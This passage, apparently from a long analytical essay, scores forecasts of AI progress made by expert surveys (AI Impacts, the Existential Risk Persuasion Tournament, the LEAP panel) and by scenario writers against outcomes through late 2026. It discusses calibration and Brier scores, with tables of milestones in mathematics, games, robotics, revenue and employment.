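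Their score was also no better than someone could have managed without knowing anything about the individual milestones. A person who expected nine of the 32 to be met, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The experts' ranking of the milestones did contain some information, because shuffling their forecasts at random among the milestones worsens the score to 0.27 on average. Levermore also thought the experts had some idea of which areas would advance fastest, but he based this on a single shuffle, which scored 0.31.

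### The same questions in 2022

The writer Scott Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, reviewed the 2016 list a few months after Levermore and called its accuracy "mind-boggling". He credited AI with one more milestone than Levermore had, the high school history essay, which the experts had forecast for exactly 2023. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than forecast and six later.

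That count has the flaw that Lehmann described. The six milestones that AI reached early all had median dates in 2026, and in 2023 no milestone due in 2026 could yet be late. Of the eleven milestones due by mid-2023, AI had reached five. That is close to the half we should expect with median dates, so Alexander's favourable verdict still holds.

His opinion changed when he looked at the repeat of the survey in the summer of 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that almost all the questions were the same and that the respondents again came from the two conferences. About 740 people answered, of whom 45 had also taken part in 2016. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the new median dates. For eight of the nine, the experts had put the chance of such an early arrival below 10%. (Alexander's own table for 2016 credits AI with two more, transcribing speech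 and generating video from a new angle, which would make eleven early arrivals.)

None of the milestones could have been late, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and Alexander was writing in June 2023. The nine early arrivals are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The eight extreme ones are stronger evidence, because no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have come so early if the experts had been well calibrated.

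The 2022 respondents gave future dates for some tasks that AI had already done. They expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten professional players, including a champion of that tournament, in 2019. They expected AI to sort unfamiliar images into classes and write simple Python programs in 2025, but it had done both by 2021.

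Alexander considered whether these were trick questions, since respondents might have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done and looked for a harder interpretation. He tested this with five milestones that judges said ChatGPT had reached. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and nobody had publicly reached these milestones when the respondents answered, so the explanation did not apply to them. The median forecasts were still four, five, five, nine and ten years. Across the whole list, the correlation between the expected order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

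### A date or a distance

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median forecast dates for tasks moved later by a median of three years. Alexander argues that many respondents have no model of when AI will be able to do a task, so they name a number of years that sounds right. They say about three years for something easy, five or ten for something harder, and fifty for something very hard. If AI happens to reach a milestone in 2023, people who said "seven years" in 2016 look prescient, while people who gave much the same answer in 2022 look foolish. He links this to Platt's Law, an old joke that advanced AI is always thirty years away.

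Respondents strongly favored round numbers. The median forecast was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 milestones in 2016, and exactly five years away for 16 of them in 2022. But these figures are also evidence against the idea that forecasts stay a constant number of years away, because for many milestones that number had halved.

The median shift of three years is also misleading, since only two dates moved by three years. Eight moved by one year, as the forecasts went from ten years away to five, and ten moved by five or six years, about the time that had passed between the surveys. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to cover all of them.

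A sensible forecaster's dates would move somewhat even without news. In 2016, respondents gave several milestones a 10% chance of being reached within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 15. After six years without success, someone who still held those views would have a new median about eleven years from 2016, one year later than before. That accounts for most or all of the small shifts. For laundry, where the dates were 2, 5.5 and 10 years away, the same reasoning adds three years, but the actual shift was 5.5. The rest of the shift could have a psychological explanation, or could simply reflect the news that robots had improved slowly.

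The 2022 respondents moved five other dates earlier: proving publishable theorems by 29 years, succeeding in a famous student mathematics contest by 24, writing a bestselling novel by 14, translating an unknown language by four, and writing simple Python programs by one. They had evidently noticed progress in language and mathematics.

Ignorance explains the forecasts for milestones that AI had already reached. A computer vision specialist has no professional reason to follow poker programs, and one who doesn't know about Pluribus can only guess from how hard the problem sounds. This explanation is largely compatible with Alexander's, because people without information are the most likely to fall back on a comfortably distant date.

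The next survey is a better test of whether respondents always place events the same number of years away. AI Impacts ran it in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. If the number of years had stayed the same, the predicted dates should have moved more than a year later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary that covers 39 tasks with about 250 estimates each, reports that the dates for most tasks moved earlier. Experts seem to repeat the same number of years when they haven't followed a subject, and a sufficiently visible event can make them stop.

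### The 2016 forecasts after ten years

The table shows the status of thirteen of the 32 milestones in December 2026. The dates are the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, counted from mid-2016. The verdicts are best estimates from published results and general news, and they count only public achievements, as Levermore's scoring does. Under his convention, a task that became feasible in June 2026 might not be done until June 2027, so a few "no" verdicts could still change.

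| Milestone | 10%, 50%, 90% dates | Reached? | Evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routinely devise and prove publishable theorems | 2026, 2066, 2106 | Mostly, 2026 | Proofs of hundreds of open problems, but people had posed the problems | Fairly high |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2031, 2051, 2071 | Yes, 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, and the best student 90 | High |
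| High-grade history essay for high school | 2018, 2023, 2031 | Yes, 2023 | GPT-4 and similar chatbots | High |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2019, 2023, 2031 | Yes, about 2024 | Large language models, for the popular languages | Fairly high |
| Phone banking as good as a human's | 2019, 2022, 2026 | Probably, about 2025 | Voice agents could handle most routine requests | Low |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2021, 2026, 2036 | Unclear | An AI-made song topped a smaller American chart in November 2025 | Low |
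| Song that passes for a new one by Taylor Swift | 2021, 2026, 2036 | Unclear | Most listeners could not tell AI music from human music, but that is an easier test | Low |
| Beat the best StarCraft players half the time | 2018, 2021, 2026 | No | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best | Medium |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2018, 2021, 2026 | No | The best-known methods needed about two hours | Medium |
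| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2018, 2020, 2022 | No | No known public result | Medium |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2018, 2021, 2026 | No | Robots folded clothes, but slowly | Medium |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2021, 2026, 2031 | No | Robots built only simple models | Fairly high |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2021, 2026, 2036 | Yes, 2026 | A robot ran a half-marathon faster than the human record | Medium |

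Of the 28 milestones with median dates up to mid-2026, AI had clearly reached 13 and probably another three. It had not reached seven, and the other five are unclear. The experts' answers implied that it would reach about 18. The true figure is between 13 and 21, so the experts got the overall pace about right, as they had in 2023.

They did much worse on individual milestones, especially where they were confident. They gave nine of the 32 milestones at least a 90% chance of being reached by 2026. AI had reached four of these (poker, grouping images, sorting long lists and answering factual questions) and probably a fifth, phone banking. It missed the other four: StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and quick learning on Atari. If the outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated group would miss four or more out of nine less than 1% of the time, but they are far from independent because three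 of the four misses involve video games.

The experts gave four milestones a chance of about 10% or less of being reached by 2026. AI reached one of them, on the Putnam competition, and arguably a second, on publishable theorems. It did not translate an unknown language from a single bilingual text, and no novel known to be written by AI became a New York Times bestseller.

With Levermore's rounding, the Brier score at ten years is about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. How the disputed songs are judged doesn't affect the score, because the experts gave them 50%. Only the verdicts on the nine confident and four sceptical forecasts affect it, and changing any one of them moves the score by 0.025.

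The respondents had a fair defence of their game forecasts, because they were asked what a leading laboratory could do if it chose to. The leading laboratories largely lost interest in StarCraft after 2019 and never made Angry Birds a priority. If one of them could have met all three missed game milestones with a year's effort, the score would improve to about 0.23. That would be only slightly better than a coin toss, and still a modest result for people forecasting their own field.

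### Words, sums, games and robots

The forecast errors were closely related to the subject of the milestone. Nine milestones were mainly about using language, including translation, transcription, reading aloud, writing essays, answering three types of question, and explaining the moves in a game. AI had reached or probably reached all nine by 2026. It reached four in 2022, about four years before their median forecast dates. It probably reached the phone banking milestone about three years after its median forecast date.

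Of the seven milestones about playing games, only the one for poker has clearly been met, in 2019 as forecast. The Atari milestone has arguably been met too. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a professional tester's scores on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set, but the milestone covered "all Atari games", and neither Levermore nor Alexander counted it. Most of the unmet milestones require a machine to learn quickly. One requires it to beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have. Grace and colleagues put that number at roughly 50,000 for the champion Lee Sedol, against perhaps a hundred million for the program that beat him.

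That match took place in March 2016, two months before the survey, and very likely made games look like the next field AI would master. The respondents seem to have assumed that the most impressive recent trend would continue, which was reasonable, but the money and the researchers then went into language models. Levermore had already judged in 2023 that text and programming had advanced faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

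In one event, robots did better than the RAND panel's record would suggest. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Honor ran the Beijing half-marathon in about 50 minutes, compared with a human record of about 57 minutes. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has. The median forecast in the 2016 survey was also 2026, which makes it among the best on the list. The 2022 respondents had pushed the date back to 2032.

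Running along a road is a narrower problem for a robot than handling clothes or small bricks. Michie compared guiding a spacecraft with walking to the tobacconist's, and running a marked course with no obstacles is more like guiding the spacecraft. A heap of washing can lie in many different ways, and the robot has to work through it by feel.

Michie's rule fits the experts' forecasts for laundry and theorems, but not for language. They were too hopeful about laundry, which feels easy to people, and far too cautious about theorems, which feel hard. People also learn to speak without effort, so by the same reasoning progress in language should have stayed slow, as it had been for sixty years. Instead, it was fast. The difference may be that the internet held an enormous amount of text to learn from and very little data on how hands move.

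### The surveys of 2019 and 2023

The 2019 survey adds little to the record. Its report, *Forecasting AI Progress* by Zhang and colleagues, covers researchers from the same conferences and some similar near-term milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. But AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, so differences between the 2016 and 2019 answers may not mean that researchers changed their minds.

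The median forecast for when AI could write a novel good enough for a bestseller list moved from 2046 in the 2016 survey to 2032 in the 2022 survey. By late 2026 AI could write a complete novel, but whether one becomes a bestseller also depends on publishers, publicity and readers' willingness to buy a novel written by AI. The forecasts were only about whether the book would be "good enough" to make the list, and nobody can show that a book that didn't sell was good enough.

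The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents, and added tasks suited to the period after ChatGPT. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents gave AI at least an even chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, downloading and fine-tuning a large language model without help, and writing a song that passes for a popular musician's work.

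AI agents could do the first two by 2026, at least two years before the date in the question. Whether AI can produce the song is as unclear as it was for the 2016 list. This is good evidence that the respondents were too cautious about software, but their forecasts can't be scored fairly until the end of 2028.

### The unsolved problem forecast for 2054

AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers again in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the results in September 2026, when some of the answers were already out of date. AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median date was about 2054.

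On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. The announcement came 21 months after the survey and 28 years before the median forecast. The date is from Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

A milestone with a median date thirty years away can still arrive early. If the yearly chance is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after thirty years, the chance of arrival in the first 21 months is about 4%. On a list of some forty milestones, one or two such surprises would be normal. This one is more serious because the experts had already made the same error on both mathematics milestones in 2016.

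By 2022 the respondents had partly corrected their overly late forecasts. The median for the Putnam competition had moved from 2051 to 2027, only about two years too late, but the median for proving publishable theorems had moved from 2066 to 2037, still a decade too late. The respondents saw that AI would soon solve hard problems with known answers, but expected it to take much longer to solve problems that nobody had solved before.

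Todd made the same mistake. He explains that he had thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult exercises and producing new insights, and he gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The early evidence supported him. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a wave of AI proofs for problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, and another was open but could be solved with known methods. At that stage, a cautious expert could reasonably say that AI was only solving problems mathematicians had not bothered to work on.

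That stopped being true in the summer of 2026. On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with proofs that a computer had checked line by line. In October it released more than 700 further solutions in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) records. Results also came from outside OpenAI. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review published in August, found 717 mentions of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of the problems, 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved. The settled problems included a question in geometry and analysis that Joram Lindenstrauss posed in 1964.

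Totals like these don't show how often AI fails, because people rarely publish failures. A fixed list of problems is more informative. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the results for 49 open problems that mathematicians had contributed and graded in advance. By autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five of them, and people working with AI had solved another five, including one of the three in the top grade, "breakthrough".

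Solving five of 49 problems that had defeated specialists is striking, but hardly routine. However, the 2016 milestone required theorems good enough for a top journal, and most papers in top journals don't settle a famous question. AI was probably meeting that standard routinely by October.

It is less clear that AI was choosing the theorems it proved. The survey's milestone required AI to generate them itself, but the best-known results of 2026 all answered questions that people had asked. Klainerman argues that the creative core of mathematics is discovering concepts, so in his view a machine that answers other people's questions does only part of the job. A judge who agrees with him would say the milestone has not yet been met. Even if AI does not satisfy that judge until 2030, the 2016 median forecast will have been 36 years too late.

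## Experts and superforecasters compared, 2022 to 2026

AI Impacts surveyed only machine learning researchers, so its results can't show whether people outside the field would have forecast AI better. Its respondents also had nothing to gain from being right. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, has since run two projects in which experts and superforecasters answer the same questions and earn rewards for accuracy.

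Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about world events. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the intelligence agency's tournament that Tetlock and colleagues described. They are good at judging probabilities, but few have special knowledge of AI.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions were about the next two or three years, and others were about threats to humanity by 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which participants forecast alone at first, then argued in teams and could revise their answers.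 They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The discussions make the two groups harder to compare, because the superforecasters had months to learn what the AI experts knew. Any differences at the end had persisted despite this exchange.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. Three were about standard tests for language models. MATH has 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions. MMLU has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including history, law and medicine. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about a text several thousand words long. A fourth question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

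The table gives the probabilities that the two groups placed on what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

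For a test score, the figure is presumably the probability that a group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A group whose median forecast was exactly right would then get 50%, so the experts' forecast for QuALITY was very close.

All eight figures are below 50%, so both groups expected slower progress. How poorly this reflects on their forecasting depends on how closely the four results were connected. If the results were independent, a well-calibrated group would get an average as low as the experts' about 4% of the time, and one as low as the superforecasters' about 0.1% of the time. But they were not independent, because better language models lay behind all four. If the results had been perfectly correlated, the chances would be about 25% for the experts and 10% for the superforecasters. The true chances are somewhere in between, so the experts may just have been unlucky,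 but bad luck is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' low average.

The Olympiad question also has the flaw Lehmann described, since it had an answer by mid-2025 only because AI had already succeeded. Without it, the averages rise to 30% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters, still a clear gap.

### Experts expected more of everything

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

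Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

On all six of these questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have had no particular insight into AI and just shared a tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI. Six questions are too few to tell, and the climate experts were not the same people as the AI experts.

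The questions on the two subjects also measured different things. A test score shows what the world's best system can do, and one laboratory can raise it. The price of hydrogen and the tonnes of carbon captured depend on whether companies build expensive plants, so predicting them is more like predicting adoption. The World Economic Forum's respondents had also been far too optimistic about adoption.

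Individual participants did no better than someone who assumed no change or extended the current trend. They beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. The public's average score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

Combining the forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, but not that it beat an extension of the past trend. This is encouraging for expert surveys, since nearly all of them report medians. But a median only cancels errors in different directions, so it could not correct the forecasts on AI, where most people were wrong in the same direction.

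The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views deserved more trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy about 2024 and their estimates of long-range risks, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A modest connection could have gone unnoticed, because it is hard to rank individuals reliably with only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that did not happen.

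More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### A monthly panel

In June 2025 the institute began a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about AI every month and is to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

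LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, with extra prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Each question comes with written rules for deciding the outcome and, where possible, a recent figure to start from. Later surveys have covered much more than test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one that covered cybercrime and asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

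For most quantities, panelists give a median, a lower figure that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and an upper figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. If a panelist is well calibrated, half of all outcomes should fall between the lower and upper figures. Collecting these ranges as well as medians makes it possible to separate each panelist's own uncertainty from disagreement between panelists. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounted for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts.

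The organisers also compared the experts who accepted their invitations with those on the original list. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about the dangers of AI, made up 28% of the experts in the first survey but 14% of those on the list. Weighting the answers to correct for this and other differences changed the main results very little.

### The panel's forecasts so far

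Very few of LEAP's forecasts have come due. Several of its questions are about the best score that any AI system will have achieved by a certain date. Because a best score can't go down, a forecast can be shown to be too low before that date, but it can't be shown to be too high until the date arrives. Any list of LEAP results from 2026 will therefore overrepresent underestimates.

In October 2026, Todd compared some of LEAP's forecasts with the outcomes and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. He is a member of the panel, and he chose which questions to discuss. The result also supports his March 2025 argument that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, although he admits that several of his own forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. The table includes the questions he discussed and two others, on driverless taxis and white-collar jobs. Forecasts are the experts'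 medians unless otherwise noted.

| Question | Forecast | Situation in 2026 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September | Too low |
| Best score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% by the end of 2026 | At least 33% before the year began | Too low |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Almost certainly too low |
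| Share of American work hours assisted by generative AI | About 4% at the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Too low, but see below |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Probably too low |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by the end of 2027 | OpenAI announced a solution in September | Depends on the rules |
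| Driverless share of American ride-hailing trips | 7% in 2027 | Roughly 1% late in the year | Not due, but looks too high |
| Growth in American white-collar jobs from January 2025 | 2% by the end of 2030 | No large change in employment | Not due |

The mathematics forecast is the clearest miss. FrontierMath's main problems might each take a doctoral student several days to solve. The best score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 19% when the panel first answered. A straight line through those two points reaches 75% in the autumn of 2028 and 90% in 2029. The median expert expected slower progress than that line, which itself turned out to be about three years too slow.

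The experts had some reason for caution, because the last few problems in a test are often the hardest or contain mistakes. Several also doubted that language models could do advanced mathematics at all, and one mathematician on the panel called them "linguistic pattern-replication machines". But about 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% by 2030, and AI has already passed that mark. The public's median forecast was 50%.

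The programming forecast was worse in that it failed within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, in which the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

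These percentages come from a very small test. At the time the hard set contained only 15 problems, and the best models had each solved one. A forecast of 14% meant two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd's 53% corresponds to eight. Earlier models had already solved three between them, so the real advance was smaller than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests. Even on so small a test, the panel's forecast was badly wrong, because it predicted five solved problems for 2030 and GPT-5.2 reached that number within a few weeks.

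Todd thinks he and others made two mistakes in forecasting such scores. They weren't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so they chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. They also thought in percentage points, although early scores on a test tend to grow by multiples. On that view, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The forecast about software tasks, from a later survey, was similarly cautious. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the estimate for the best system was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters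 and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

That left nearly eight months to gain another 18 minutes. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track. Extending the trend would also have been more accurate than the panel. In 2025 one panelist had written that such time horizons were growing by a factor of four to ten a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, those rates give about 4 to 7.5 hours at the end of December. All three medians were below that range.

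### Work, money and driverless cars

The experts appear to have underestimated AI use at work too, but they may have overestimated its growth. LEAP told them that generative AI was assisting with 2% of American work hours in November 2024. The economists who produced that estimate later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Panelists who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 thought they were predicting that the share would double. If the revised estimate is right and the 5.7% comes from a comparable measurement, the share grew by about 40%, and the forecast was too low because the starting figure was too low.

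The revision also affects how to interpret the forecast for 2030. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours by then, which was nine times the figure shown in the survey but only about four times the revised one. If that forecast proves accurate, it will be hard to know whether the experts understood adoption or whether they overestimated growth from a starting figure that was too low.

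All kinds of forecasters underestimated revenue. Superforecasters predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which was already too low by July, according to Todd. This is not quite settled, because revenue can fall and the companies have counted sales through partners differently. But Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year by September, and The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's figure at about $50 billion at the end of November. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may have been too high.

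The panel was right that AI would have no large effect on total employment by now. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could raise it to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that has not ended. LEAP's most specific forecast on employment is that white-collar jobs will grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% on the earlier trend. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of at least 4%. Even the final figures won't be enough to tell how much of any slowdown AI caused.

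The experts' forecast for driverless taxis is the one most likely to prove an overestimate, and Todd does not discuss it. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, while superforecasters expected 2% and 8%. The share was about 0.27% at the end of 2024, when Waymo, the largest operator, was providing about 150,000 rides a week. By November 2026, according to Fortune, it was providing more than half a million. This suggests a share of roughly 1%, unless the whole market has grown a lot. The share would have to rise about sevenfold by 2027 to match the experts' forecast, but only double to match the superforecasters'.

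If the superforecasters turn out to be right about driverless taxis, the pattern will match the 2022 tournament. Experts will have been more accurate about AI's test performance, and superforecasters about something that depends on building vehicles and getting permission to run them. One panelist wrote that at every point in the past, success with driverless cars had "seemed much closer than in actuality".

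### One announcement and two possible scores

In the summer of 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. The median was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, which implies a median date in the late 2030s. In December 2024, machine learning researchers had given AI Impacts a median date of about 2054 for a similar problem. LEAP's question was easier because help from AI would count, but its experts were still much closer to the actual date, September 2026.

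A quarter of the panel gave the event at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. Many of the optimists cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, which later reports identified as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, announced the solution to that problem. A sceptic on the panel quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

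Many of the low forecasts were based instead on the Clay institute's prize rules. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so some panelists thought an official solution by 2027 almost impossible, however good AI became. They were in effect answering a different question from the experts who thought about the mathematics. If the announcement is enough to settle LEAP's question, the median forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor. If the question requires the institute's recognition, the answer for 2027 will probably be no, and the same forecast will score 0.01.

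Experts and superforecasters have given similar answers to most of LEAP's questions. Where they differed in the early surveys, superforecasters usually expected less progress, as they had in 2022. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress than experts. For example, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

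Superforecasters had also changed their minds more than experts about AI's importance. LEAP asked panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 points to 0.17. Superforecasters are supposed to be good at revising their views when the evidence changes, but their larger revision doesn't show that the new figure is correct.

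### Forecasters who expected faster progress

Some groups expected more from AI than LEAP's experts did. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the year's progress in AI, and 421 people took part. Most were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

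The forecasters did well at predicting AI's results on five tests. For FrontierMath they forecast 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine learning research. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and about 13 too low on one of ordinary computer use, but seven too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults. The errors went in both directions, which is consistent with the group having no strong bias, at least over a single year.

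Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, as the 2022 tournament would suggest.

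*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes the following years almost month by month, with AI taking over AI research during 2027. Its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo was already known for a 2021 essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that the essay's technical forecasts held up well, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then AI agents, but that most of its political and cultural forecasts did not.

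In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in February 2026. For each measure, they estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was taking twice as long. They estimated an overall pace of about 0.65. In the scenario, for example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 85% in the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, up from 72% when they wrote the scenario. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. Its revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year compared with the scenario's $18 billion.

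The overall figure depends on how one combines the measures. Averaging by category gives between 0.58 and 0.66, while averaging individual predictions gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower, less flattering numbers, but raised their estimate to about 0.75 in July 2026 as more data came in. Todd also notes that the scenario described what its authors thought most likely, rather than their median forecast. When a development could easily take much longer than expected but not much less time, the most likely date comes before the median, so some delay was to be expected even if their underlying beliefs were right.

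In November 2026 the same group reached a very different conclusion about how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate is rough and covers only one company. But in the group's forecasts from less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group.

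## How the choice of respondents shapes the forecast

LEAP's experts expected driverless taxis to spread much faster than the superforecasters did. Both groups answered the same question, so surveying only the experts would have produced a very different forecast from surveying only the superforecasters. Who chooses to reply can also shift the result. But a different choice of respondents can change the forecast without making it more or less accurate.

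### Four groups and one question

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking four groups the same survey questions in 2012 and 2013. Respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined here as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts later used the same term for a harder standard, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last three columns of the table give the median years.

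| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
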